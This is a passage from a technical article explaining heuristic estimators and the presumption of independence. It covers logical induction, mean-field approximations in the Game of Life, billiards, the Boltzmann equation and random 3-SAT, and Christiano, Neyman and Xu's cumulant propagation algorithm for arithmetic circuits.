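G(S | Π) = N m + (f(x₁) − m) + ... + (f(xₖ) − m).

Suppose f(x) is a digit from 0 to 9, so m is 4.5, and f(x) is 7 for all 1,000 inputs sampled at random from 2²⁵⁶. The deductive estimate of S rises by only 1,000 × 2.5 = 2,500, while an inductive estimator raises its estimate to about 7 × 2²⁵⁶.

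The inductive estimate is the better guess here, as it was for the scores, but it depends on how we chose the inputs. If someone had searched for 1,000 inputs that give 7, the inductive revision would be a mistake. The deductive revision would still be right, because those 1,000 terms are part of the sum however we found them. The size of the inductive revision also depends on how many cases we have already seen, while the deductive revision for each case depends only on the difference between f(xᵢ) and its earlier estimate.

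Christiano, Neyman and Xu compare reasoning from a circuit's definition to predicting an effect from its cause, and sampling the circuit's outputs to inferring a cause from its effect. A doctor who knows that a patient has measles can predict a rash, and a doctor who sees a rash can infer measles. Similarly, a circuit's definition implies facts about the circuit that make it output 1 more or less often. Someone who samples the circuit reasons backwards, from its outputs to the existence of some such fact.

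They concede that they cannot define this distinction formally. Randomness does not capture it, because a program that chose its sample with a fixed, random-looking formula would be deterministic but would explain no more than before. They expect most real reasoning to combine both directions. They focus on deduction because it has received less formal study and they think it is more likely to follow simple general rules.

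The distinction also affects the six properties. An inductive estimator must treat the fact that f(x₁) = 7 as relevant to f(x₂), while a deductive estimator ignores it unless an argument links the two values. So we cannot say whether an estimator handles irrelevant arguments correctly until we have decided which kind we want.

### Probabilities for sentences

Logicians had worked for decades on the related problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such statements, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because a true conclusion follows from anything. So, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, a perfect probabilistic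 reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950, and others later tried to relax the rule. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a weaker form for reasoners with limited time. One way to weaken the rule is to apply it only after someone has proved that A implies B, but this leaves open which probabilities to use before then. In 1964 Haim Gaifman described what consistent beliefs would look like for a reasoner with unlimited time, but his description does not tell a limited reasoner what to believe now. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a probability distribution over sentences with many attractive properties, but Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no program can even approximate it.

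Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. For each sentence there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Prices change daily as a slow process produces new theorems. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Classical probability theory uses a similar rule but doesn't require the strategies to be efficient, so a trader who knew a theorem could exploit anyone who did not.

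This requirement has many consequences. If there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. It also learns that two claims are mutually exclusive before it can settle either one, and its prices become consistent in the limit. According to *On Learning to Prove* (2019), consistency can still fail at any finite time, which allows the theory to describe a limited reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have asked of such a reasoner, and their algorithm has 12 of them.

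They also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on when, whereas a heuristic estimator has to give a reasonable answer quickly.

A logical inductor also has no way to take a heuristic argument as input. It learns from the theorems that appear, much as a sampler learns from cases, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as purely inductive. Supplying the density calculation for twin primes would not change the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture. It would start to rely on such calculations only after many of them had predicted well.

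*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, opens with a question about Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. How much should this proof raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs lie exactly 2 apart? A heuristic estimator that already incorporated the density calculation would put the probability near 1, so Zhang's theorem would barely change it. A logical inductor would instead have to estimate from past cases how often theorems like Zhang's are followed by proofs of statements like the twin prime conjecture.

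Christiano, Neyman and Xu see themselves in much the same position as a logical inductor, since they trust heuristic arguments largely because such arguments have often made good predictions. They want an estimator that encodes what they have learned as rules a program can apply to new arguments.

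## Mean-field approximations in physics and combinatorics

For more than a century, physicists have found that presuming independence often works, mostly while studying systems of many interacting parts. A full description of such a system is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of states. A hundred parts with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A *mean-field approximation* replaces the joint distribution with a separate distribution for each part, and lets each part evolve in response to the average behaviour of the others. If the parts are all alike, one distribution is enough. Treating the two inputs of every gate in a circuit as independent applies the same idea to a computation.

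### Conway's Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours. All the cells change at once at each step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

Suppose a proportion ρ of the cells are alive and we presume that they are independent. A cell then has exactly three live neighbours with probability 56ρ³(1 − ρ)⁵ and exactly two with probability 28ρ²(1 − ρ)⁶. The proportion alive after the next step is therefore

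(1 − ρ) × 56ρ³(1 − ρ)⁵ + ρ × [28ρ²(1 − ρ)⁶ + 56ρ³(1 − ρ)⁵] = 28ρ³(1 − ρ)⁵(3 − ρ).

If cells start out independent with a density of 50%, the formula gives a density of 27% after one step. This first step is exact, and *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) reports the same figure from simulation. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 32%, 36% and then 37%, where the density stays. The formula also leaves a density of about 19% unchanged, but this value is unstable, and lower densities shrink to zero.

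*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) describes simulations of the Game of Life on a grid of 201 by 201 cells, with 30 random starts at each density. For starting densities between about 7% and 70%, nearly all the runs ended with about 2.9% of the cells alive. From a start at 50%, the mean-field formula predicts about thirteen times too many live cells. From a start at 60%, it predicts that everything dies, because it gives a density of 15% after one step, which is below the 19% it requires for survival.

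The independence assumption first fails at the second step, because the states of neighbouring cells then depend on some of the same starting cells. The 3 × 3 squares around two cells that lie side by side have six cells in common. If each cell starts alive with probability 50%, independently of the others, both cells are alive after one step with probability 417/4,096, or 10.2%. Independence would give 0.273², or 7.5%.

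Over many steps these links build up into large patterns. According to *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state* (2014), chance variations in density open up empty bubbles. A dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead, so an empty region can fill only from its edges. In *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life* (2018), Cornu and Hilhorst tracked the resulting slow fall in density on grids of up to 512 by 512 cells.

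Mostly small patterns that maintain themselves survive in the end. The simplest is the block, a 2 × 2 square of live cells. Each of its cells has three live neighbours, so the block lasts forever if nothing disturbs it. Independent cells at a density of 2.9% would have only 0.23 live neighbours on average, and under the formula, their density would fall to 0.2% in one step.

We can reduce the error by tracking the probabilities of small patterns as well as the density. To predict the next step, we build larger patterns out of overlapping small ones and presume that two overlapping patterns are independent given the cells they share, as in Tao's advanced heuristic. If every live cell in the final state belonged to a block, a random 2 × 2 window would be full with probability 0.029/4, or 0.7%. If cells were independent at the same density, the probability would be less than one in a million.

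Tracking 2 × 2 patterns would capture this difference, but not where the blocks end. Two live cells side by side are as often the bottom row of a block as the top row, so the approximation would place two more live cells above a full block about half the time. Tracking 3 × 3 patterns removes this error, because a 3 × 3 pattern can include both rows of a block and the empty row beyond them. But the number of patterns to track grows quickly, from 16 of size 2 × 2 to 512 of size 3 × 3 and about 33 million of size 5 × 5.

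### Fifteen billiard balls

In the billiard example from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 15 balls of radius 1 centimetre start at random places in the left half of a frictionless table that is 1 metre by 2 metres. Each ball moves at 1 metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to find the probability that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds.

The state of the table at any moment consists of 60 numbers, a position and a velocity in two directions for each of the 15 balls. If we divide the range of each number into ten intervals, the joint distribution needs 10⁶⁰ probabilities. The mean-field approximation presumes that different balls are independent but keeps the relation between each ball's position and velocity. All the balls then have the same distribution over four numbers, which needs 10⁴ probabilities at the same resolution.

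To move this distribution forward by a short time, we shift each position according to its velocity and reflect it at the walls. For collisions, we treat the other 14 balls as random draws from the same distribution. This gives the chance that a ball at a given place and velocity hits another, and the spread of velocities it would have afterwards. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of balls, so the same method would handle 10²⁰ gas molecules, which we could not simulate even once.

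After 20 seconds, each ball is in the left half with probability extremely close to ½, and the difference from ½ shrinks exponentially with time. If we again presume that the balls are independent, the probability that most of them are on the left is also very close to ½.

The mean-field calculation leaves out one way for the balls to stay on the left. If they all start at well-separated positions and move almost parallel to the table's short side, they can stay there for a long time without colliding. A ball stays near its starting line for t seconds only if its direction is within an angle of roughly 1/t of vertical. The probability of this is proportional to 1/t, so the probability that all 15 balls do it is proportional to 1/t¹⁵. The calculation misses this because it assumes that every pair of balls has a new, independent chance of colliding at every moment.

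A power of t eventually exceeds any decaying exponential. Suppose for illustration that the bias in the mean-field calculation is e^(−t), and ignore constant factors. After 20 seconds this bias is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, far more than the 3 × 10⁻²⁰ from the vertical balls. After 100 seconds it is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while the vertical balls contribute 10⁻³⁰. The answer of ½ is still very accurate, but an estimate of the bias that left out the vertical balls would be too small by a factor of more than ten trillion.

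### Molecular chaos

Ludwig Boltzmann used the same presumption for gases in 1872. Let f(v) be the density of molecules with velocity v at a given place and time. Boltzmann took the rate of collisions between molecules with velocities v and w to be proportional to f(v)f(w), as if the velocities of two molecules about to collide were independent. This assumption is called *molecular chaos*. A collision that turns velocities v and w into v′ and w′ removes a molecule with velocity v, and the reverse collision adds one. The net effect on f(v) is proportional to f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w), which we add up over all collision partners and angles. Combining this with the motion of the molecules between collisions gives the *Boltzmann equation* for f.

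The equation implies that the entropy of the gas, a measure of how spread out f is, never decreases. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that this could not follow from Newtonian mechanics. Suppose a gas has escaped from a bottle into a room, and we reverse the velocity of every molecule. Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, so the molecules retrace their paths into the bottle and the entropy falls. But the Boltzmann equation depends only on f, and it predicts that the reversed gas stays spread out.

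The standard reply is that molecular chaos applies to molecules before they collide, not after, because a collision correlates their velocities. In a thin gas, each molecule has collided with only a few of the N others, so only about one pair in N is correlated, and ignoring these correlations normally does no harm. In the reversed gas, however, those are exactly the pairs that are about to collide, so the presumption of independence is wrong for nearly every collision, although it is right for nearly every pair.

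This explains why the equation fails for the reversed gas, but not why real gases resemble the original rather than the reversed one. *The Hidden Second Law of Thermodynamics behind the Boltzmann-Grad Limit* (2026) objects that an assumption that holds only before collisions already contains a direction of time. To answer this objection, one would have to assume independence only at the start and prove that it persists.

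### Hard spheres over long times

Oscar Lanford did this in 1975 for hard spheres, idealised balls that interact only when they touch. His proof covers a fraction of the *mean free time*, the average time between a molecule's collisions, which in ordinary air is a billionth of a second or less. The proof expands the state of the gas at time t into a series over possible collision histories. The nth term grows like Cⁿtⁿ for some constant C, so the series converges only when t is small.

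Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed this limit. Their theorem concerns about 1/ε^(d−1) spheres of diameter ε in open space of any dimension d ≥ 2, a scaling that keeps the mean free time fixed as ε shrinks. In three dimensions, for example, about 10⁸ spheres of diameter 10⁻⁴ would fill less than a ten-thousandth of a unit volume. The theorem assumes that the spheres start out independent, except that they cannot overlap, and that the Boltzmann equation has a solution up to the chosen time, with very few molecules at high velocities.

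Under these conditions, the joint density of any group of up to |ln ε| spheres differs from the product of their individual Boltzmann densities by at most ε^θ in total, where θ is a positive constant that depends only on the dimension. The result therefore proves the presumption of independence as well as the Boltzmann equation. It holds for as long as the solution to the Boltzmann equation exists, but nobody knows how long that is for general starting conditions.

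The proof divides time into short layers and at the end of each one separates the independent part of the joint density from the *cumulants*, which measure the remaining dependence within each group. For two spheres, the cumulant is the joint density minus the product of the separate ones, much like a covariance. Deng and colleagues explain why the proof cannot simply show that if the cumulants are small at the end of one layer, they are small at the end of the next. Reversing every velocity doesn't change the size of the cumulants, so the same argument would show that the reversed gas also follows the Boltzmann equation, when in fact it returns to its starting state.

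The proof therefore has to track where the cumulants came from. At each layer it replaces the independent part with the Boltzmann solution, without expanding it further, and traces only the cumulants back to time zero, as a sum over the collision histories that connect the spheres in a group. The important histories are those with *recollisions*, which are collisions between spheres already connected through earlier collisions.

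Each additional recollision multiplies the number of possible histories by at most a power of |ln ε|, but it multiplies the probability of each history by a positive power of ε. With made-up exponents, if the first factor is |ln ε|² and the second is √ε, then at ε = 10⁻¹² they are about 760 and one in a million, and their product is less than 0.001. Histories with many recollisions therefore add very little. Most of the paper is spent proving the second bound. An algorithm cuts each history into pieces of one or two collisions and orders them so that enough of the recollisions reduce the probability.

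Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extended the theorem to a periodic box in two or three dimensions, where a sphere that leaves on one side returns on the other. This was harder because a fixed number of spheres can collide only a limited number of times in open space, but without limit in a periodic box. They then combined the theorem with earlier results on the Boltzmann equation to derive the equations of fluid motion, including the compressible Euler and incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, from the motion of the spheres. David Hilbert had asked for such a derivation in 1900.

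The theorem for the periodic box requires the product of the time, the collision rate and the size of the solution to be much smaller than √(ln |ln ε|). Even for ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that square root is only about 2.3, so the theorem describes the limit of ever smaller spheres and gives no useful guarantee for a real gas. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) add in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* that the fluid equations follow only under strong smoothness assumptions, which shock waves violate. They write that a direct derivation for fluids that are not dilute is far from understood.

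Real molecules also exert forces at a distance. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) extends the long-time result to particles that repel each other within a short range. Collisions between such particles take time, so a third particle can join before the first two separate. The paper describes an OpenAI preprint of 6 October 2026 that reaches a related result by a different proof. The preprint allows some attraction between the particles, but it covers only three dimensions and gives no rate of convergence. The case of forces with unlimited range is still open.

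All these theorems assume that the particles start out independent. In *Irreversibility and randomness*, Dekkers and Landsman (2025) call justifying this assumption a major open problem. The theorems also describe nearly all starting states without identifying the exceptions, which include Loschmidt's reversed gas.

### Removing one variable

The *cavity method* applies a more careful version of the presumption of independence to problems with random constraints. In random 3-SAT, there are n true-or-false variables and αn clauses. Each clause forbids one of the eight combinations of values for three variables, with both the variables and the combination chosen at random. The problem is to find the values of α for which some assignment usually satisfies all the clauses.

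Each clause rules out an eighth of the assignments, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(7/8)^(αn), which grows with n when α is less than about 5.19. This expectation is exact but a poor guide to a typical problem. With n = 1,000 and α = 5, the average is about 10¹¹ solutions, yet almost every such problem has none. The average is high because rare problems with enormous numbers of solutions dominate it.

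The cavity method removes one variable x, together with its clauses. The other variables in those clauses were connected through x. Once x is gone, the shortest path of clauses between any two of them is usually long when n is large, so we presume that they are independent. A clause forces the value of x when neither of its other two variables satisfies it. If each fails to satisfy it with probability p, the clause forces x with probability p². We can calculate p in the same way, by removing each of those variables in turn, and look for a value of p that the calculation reproduces.

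This simple version fails when α is close to the limit, because the solutions then split into many separate clusters. The value of one variable gives information about which cluster a solution belongs to, and so about variables far away. In 2002 Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina, building on work with Giorgio Parisi, presumed independence only within each cluster and calculated how the forced values vary between clusters. They found a limit of about 4.27 for 3-SAT and turned the calculation into an algorithm that finds solutions to very large problems close to that limit.

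Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun later proved that the prediction is exact for clauses of k variables when k is large enough. The limit, where problems change from usually solvable to usually unsolvable, is then close to 2ᵏ ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, which is ½ below the value estimated from the expected number of solutions. Their proof does not cover 3-SAT, for which the proved bounds are about 3.52 and 4.49, so the figure of 4.27 remains a heuristic estimate.

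### When parts meet again

Mean-field estimates are accurate when the parts that interact are otherwise only weakly connected. They work for a dilute gas because a molecule rarely collides with one it has already affected, directly or through other molecules, and for random 3-SAT because the paths between a variable's neighbours that don't pass through the variable are long. They would also work for the Game of Life if every cell drew eight new neighbours at random from a huge grid at each step. On the real grid, a cell keeps the same eight neighbours, so their states become correlated.

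A mean-field approximation can still work when objects have interacted before. A billiard ball collides about once every three seconds, or roughly seven times in 20 seconds, and with only 14 possible partners it will probably hit one of them twice. But because the balls are round, each collision magnifies small differences in direction, typically by a factor of a hundred or more. After a few collisions, you can infer almost nothing about where a ball started from its present direction. The vertical balls are the exception because they never collide. Blocks in the Game of Life don't get scrambled either, since each step reproduces the block exactly.

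This makes it hard to certify a mean-field estimate in advance, because a system that usually scrambles information about its past may also contain rare arrangements that preserve it. Christiano and colleagues point out that such an estimate would be completely wrong about a physical system that gives rise to complex life. Proving the estimate for a large system would require proving that life is unlikely to evolve there, and they don't see how to do this even for a very large billiard table. An imbalance of balls between the table's two halves is a source of usable energy, and nobody has shown that self-copying arrangements of balls could not use it.

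## Cumulant propagation

In an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe *cumulant propagation*, an estimator that keeps whichever correlations someone points out and sets the rest to zero. A mean-field calculation instead drops the correlations between the parts of a system, or keeps a set of them that a person has fixed in advance.

Cumulant propagation applies to *arithmetic circuits*, which resemble Boolean circuits but operate on real numbers. Each node is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The inputs z₁, z₂ and so on are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the problem is to estimate the average value of the last node. Every such circuit computes a polynomial, so we could multiply out the polynomial and average each term exactly, but a product of 100 sums of two inputs has 2¹⁰⁰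 terms.

### Propagating means

The simplest version, *mean propagation*, goes through the nodes in order and estimates a mean μ for each. An input has mean 0, and a constant's mean is its value. For a sum, we add the two estimates, which introduces no new error. For a product, we multiply them, which presumes that the two factors are independent.

In the circuit for (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate for the product is 0. The true mean is 1, because the product expands to z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², and only z₂² has a non-zero mean.

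The circuit for z², where z is a standard Gaussian, shows the problem most simply. Its one gate multiplies z by itself, and mean propagation treats the two factors as independent. It therefore estimates the average as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

### Propagating covariances

*Covariance propagation* also estimates the variance of every node and the covariance of every pair. Let σ_ab be the covariance of nodes a and b, and σ_aa the variance of a. If k = a + b, the rules are

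- μ_k = μ_a + μ_b
- σ_jk = σ_ja + σ_jb for every earlier node j
- σ_kk = σ_aa + 2σ_ab + σ_bb.

If k = a × b, they are

- μ_k = μ_a μ_b + σ_ab
- σ_jk = σ_ja μ_b + σ_jb μ_a for every earlier node j
- σ_kk = σ_ab² + 2σ_ab μ_a μ_b + σ_aa σ_bb + σ_aa μ_b² + σ_bb μ_a².

In the example, z₁ + z₂ and 1 + z₂ both contain z₂, so their covariance is the variance of z₂, which is 1. The estimated mean of the product is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, the correct value.

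The rules for sums are exact, and so is the rule for the mean of a product. The presumption comes in when we need the covariance of a product XY with a third node Z. Let X′, Y′ and Z′ be the deviations of the three variables from their means. Then

Cov(XY, Z) = E[Y] Cov(X, Z) + E[X] Cov(Y, Z) + E[X′Y′Z′].

The last term depends on all three variables at once, and covariances don't determine it. Covariance propagation sets it to 0, which is correct when X, Y and Z are *jointly Gaussian*, meaning that every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. Reversing the signs of all the deviations leaves a joint Gaussian distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of X′Y′Z′, so the average of X′Y′Z′ must be 0. The rule for the variance of a product also assumes joint Gaussians.

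The inputs and their sums are jointly Gaussian, so covariance propagation handles the first multiplication in a circuit exactly, and errors appear only after that. Suppose we calculate z⁶ for a standard Gaussian input z by forming s = z × z, then s × s, then (s × s) × s. Covariance propagation gives the correct mean and variance of s, 1 and 2, and the correct mean of s × s, 3. But it estimates the covariance of s × s with s as 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, when the true covariance is 12, because s is the square of a Gaussian and its distribution is far from Gaussian. It therefore estimates the mean of z⁶ as 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, when the true value is 15.

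### Joint cumulants

To correct such errors we need a measure of how three or more variables interact that leaves out whatever their means and covariances already explain. Joint cumulants provide one. The *partition formula* defines them:

E[X₁X₂...Xₙ] = the sum, over every way of dividing the n variables into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants.

We write κ(X, Y) for the cumulant of a group containing X and Y. For a single variable there is only one way to form groups, so κ(X) = E[X]. For two variables the formula gives E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y), so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three variables can be divided in five ways:

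E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X, Y, Z).

Every term except the last depends only on means and covariances. The last term, κ(X, Y, Z), is the remainder, and it equals E[X′Y′Z′], which covariance propagation omits.

The Boolean circuit used earlier to illustrate heuristic estimators has a three-way interaction of this kind. Its gates P = z₁ XOR z₃, Q = z₁ OR z₂ and R = z₂ OR z₃ have means 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4. P has zero covariance with Q and with R, while Q and R have covariance 1/16. From the means and covariances alone, we would estimate the probability that all three gates are 1 as 9/32 + 1/32 = 5/16. The true probability is 1/4, so κ(P, Q, R) = −1/16. This cumulant reflects a constraint that cannot be seen by looking at the gates in pairs, namely that Q and R cannot both be 0 when P is 1.

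Christiano, Neyman and Xu use cumulants to generalise the presumption of independence. They say that a set of n variables has *no n-way interaction* if every cumulant that involves all of them and no other variables is zero. Without information about such an interaction, the default is to assume there is none. For two variables, this includes the original rule, since setting κ(X, Y) = 0 gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For three variables, it gives an estimate of E[XYZ] from the means and covariances.

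Because the definition allows a variable to appear more than once, it is stricter than zero covariance. In the example at the start, X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². These variables are dependent but have covariance 0. Their dependence shows up in the third cumulant, κ(X, X, Y) = 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9. Two bounded variables are independent if and only if every cumulant that involves both of them is zero.

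### Four variables in two pairs

Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, and their only non-zero covariances are Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. Multiplying the four means gives an estimate of 0 for E[ABCD].

The partition formula has 15 terms for four variables. Any term with a variable on its own is 0, because that variable's mean is 0. This leaves three ways of forming pairs and the group of all four:

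E[ABCD] = κ(A, B)κ(C, D) + κ(A, C)κ(B, D) + κ(A, D)κ(B, C) + κ(A, B, C, D).

If A and B are the same toss of a coin, scored +1 or −1, and C and D are the same toss of a second coin, then the first term is 1, the next two are 0, and the last is 0 by default. The estimate is therefore 1, which is correct because ABCD is always 1.

The default could still be wrong in either direction. Suppose a switch is on half the time. When it is on, A and B both equal √2 times the first toss, and when it is off, both are 0. C and D work the same way, with the second toss and a switch that is also on half the time. The means and covariances are as before. If one switch controls both pairs, ABCD is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 2. If C and D are on exactly when A and B are off, the average is 0. The four-way cumulant is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and someone who knows only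 the covariances has no reason to favour either. The same argument supports guessing zero for an unknown covariance.

### Why the default is Gaussian

The cumulants of a single variable are the coefficients in a power series for the logarithm of an average:

K(t) = ln E[e^(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + ...

Here κ₁ is the mean, κ₂ is the variance, and κₙ is the joint cumulant of n copies of X. A Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² has K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2, so all its cumulants from the third up are 0. Conversely, if those cumulants are all 0, then K(t) has this form, and X is Gaussian because K determines the distribution. For several variables, K is the logarithm of E[e^(t₁X₁ + ... + tₙXₙ)], and by the same reasoning the variables are jointly Gaussian if all their third and higher cumulants are 0.

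The logarithm also makes cumulants suited to measuring dependence. If some of the variables are independent of the others, the average splits into a product and its logarithm into a sum, so no term mixes the two groups. A joint cumulant is therefore 0 whenever its variables divide into two independent groups, a standard lemma stated in *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (2025).

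Unlike cumulants, ordinary moments do not generally add when independent variables are summed. For a coin scored ±1, the average fourth power is 1, but for the sum of two independent coins it is 8. The fourth cumulant is −2 for one coin and −4 for the sum. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe the cumulants as essentially the only statistics of this kind that are additive.

They give a second reason for the Gaussian default, the rule of *maximum entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the rule is to choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit the known facts. Any other choice would add structure that the facts do not require. If the known facts are the means and covariances, the rule gives the joint Gaussian, whose variables are independent if all the covariances between them are 0. So the rule supports both the presumption of independence for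 pairs and the zero default for three-way interactions.

The support is weaker when some covariances are missing. Suppose X, Y and Z each have variance 1, and X and Z each have covariance 0.9 with Y. Maximum entropy estimates Cov(X, Z) as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Setting it to 0 because nobody has calculated it would contradict the known covariances, which require it to be between 0.62 and 1.

Maximum entropy also fails to justify the default once we know cumulants above the second. Suppose X is symmetric around 0 with variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100. If we set the sixth cumulant to 0, the partition formula gives an average of 1,515 for X⁶. But X could be almost always a standard Gaussian and take a value very close to 100 or −100 with probability one in a million. The rare values add about 100 to the fourth cumulant and only 0.01 to the variance, but about a million to the average of X⁶. Making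 them rarer and larger brings the entropy closer to the Gaussian's and raises the average of X⁶ without limit, so no distribution with these cumulants has the most entropy. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also do not think an estimate of infinity could be the basis of a reasonable algorithm.

No distribution fits the default in such cases. This follows from *Marcinkiewicz's theorem*, which states that K(t) cannot be a polynomial of degree 3 or more near 0 (*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, 2026). If a variable has a non-zero third cumulant, infinitely many of its higher cumulants must also be non-zero. *A measure of non-Gaussianity for quantum states* (2008) gives a version for several variables. A real joint distribution can therefore satisfy the assumptions of covariance propagation, but once we keep a non-zero third cumulant and set all higher ones to zero, no random variables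 have the cumulants we are using. The resulting estimate can still be close, since the calculation only uses a limited number of cumulants.

### Arguments as lists of cumulants

In the full algorithm, an argument is a list of groups of nodes whose cumulants the estimator should track. The estimator merges all the lists in Π and goes through the tracked cumulants in order, starting with the earliest nodes. It uses 0 for any cumulant it needs that is not on the merged list.

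Each type of node has its own rule. A constant c has mean c, and all its other cumulants are 0. For an input, only the variance is non-zero, and it equals 1. Cumulants add over sums, so κ(a + b, Y, ...) = κ(a, Y, ...) + κ(b, Y, ...). For a product, the cumulant is

κ(ab, Y, Z, ...) = κ(a, b, Y, Z, ...) + the sum of κ(a, J) κ(b, K),

where J and K range over all the ways of dividing the other nodes Y, Z, ... between a and b. With one other node, this gives

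κ(ab, Y) = κ(a, b, Y) + κ(a, Y)κ(b) + κ(a)κ(b, Y),

which is the rule from covariance propagation with the three-way term restored. The rule is a case of the Leonov–Shiryaev formula. As *Subspace embeddings with the rerandomized SRHT* (2026) describes it, that formula keeps exactly those partitions of the factors that connect all the products.

We can follow the algorithm on z⁴, calculated as s = z × z and then s × s. The true averages of z² and z⁴ are 1 and 3.

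| Tracked cumulants | Estimate for z² | Estimate for z⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | 0 |
| Add κ(z, z) | 1 | 1 |
| Add κ(s, s) | 1 | 1 |
| Add κ(s, z, z) | 1 | 3 |

Tracking κ(z, z) = 1 corrects the mean of s. The estimate for s × s is then 1 × 1 plus the variance κ(s, s), which the algorithm sets to 0 because it is not yet tracked. Tracking κ(s, s) alone doesn't change the estimate. By the product rule, κ(s, s) is κ(z, z, s) plus two terms that contain the mean of z, which is 0, and the algorithm still sets κ(z, z, s) to 0. If we also track κ(z, z, s), the product rule gives κ(z, z)κ(z, z) + κ(z, z)κ(z, z) = 2. The variance of s becomes 2 and the estimate for z⁴ becomes 3.

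Adding κ(s, z, z) without κ(s, s) would also have left the estimate at 1. So whether an argument changes the estimate can depend on which other arguments are present. Covariance propagation gives 3 immediately because its rule for the variance of a product includes these terms.

The same method applies to the Boolean circuit if we write its gates as arithmetic on 0s and 1s. For two bits x and y, x AND y is xy, x OR y is x + y − xy, and x XOR y is x + y − 2xy. The inputs are bits with mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The output is S XOR T, where S = P AND Q and T = P AND R. It is 1 with probability 16/64, but treating all gates as independent gave 30/64. Covariance propagation gives 10/64, because it accounts for the P that S and T share but not for the three-way dependence among P, Q and R. Including κ(P, Q, R) = −1/16 raises the estimate to 14/64, and also including κ(P, R, S) = −1/64 gives exactly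 16/64. A complete argument would also list the cumulants of earlier nodes that the algorithm uses to calculate these two.

### Cost

Mean propagation takes one step per node. Covariance propagation visits every pair of nodes, so its number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes. Each further order of cumulants multiplies the work. A circuit of 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 pairs, 167 million groups of three and 42 billion groups of four, counting groups in which a node repeats.

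An argument can reduce this computation by including a list of the groups of nodes that matter. If we track only the covariances of listed pairs, the time is proportional to the size of the circuit plus the number of pairs on the list. As we add pairs, the estimate approaches that of full covariance propagation. A list saves much more time when the groups are large. There are about 10²⁹ groups of 50 among 100 nodes, so tracking them all is impossible, but an argument can list just the one that matters.

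The product rule sums over every way to divide the other nodes between a and b, and the number of ways doubles with each additional node. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that most terms in this sum are 0, since they contain untracked cumulants. By computing only the rest, the algorithm can run in time roughly proportional to the square of the number of tracked cumulants.

### Which of the six properties it has

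According to Christiano, Neyman and Xu, cumulant propagation has every property they ask of a heuristic estimator except respect for proofs. It gives a constant node its exact value. It is linear because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The order and repetition of arguments make no difference because the algorithm merges their lists of cumulants, and tracking a cumulant that never enters the calculation leaves the estimate unchanged. If the algorithm tracks nothing that connects X and Y, its estimate for XY is the product of its estimates for X and Y.

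Cumulant propagation does not satisfy respect for proofs, because an argument can only be a list of cumulants, not a proof of a fact about the circuit. For example, (z²)(z²)(z²) and (z × z²)² are provably equal, so their estimates should agree once the estimator is given the proof, but covariance propagation gives 7 for the first and 3 for the second. The algorithm can also produce negative estimates for squares, and for Boolean circuits it can produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose three events each have probability 0.1 and no two ever occur together. Each covariance is −0.01, so the default estimate for all three occurring together is 0.001 − 3 × 0.001 = −0.002. The true probability is 0, since even two of them never occur together.

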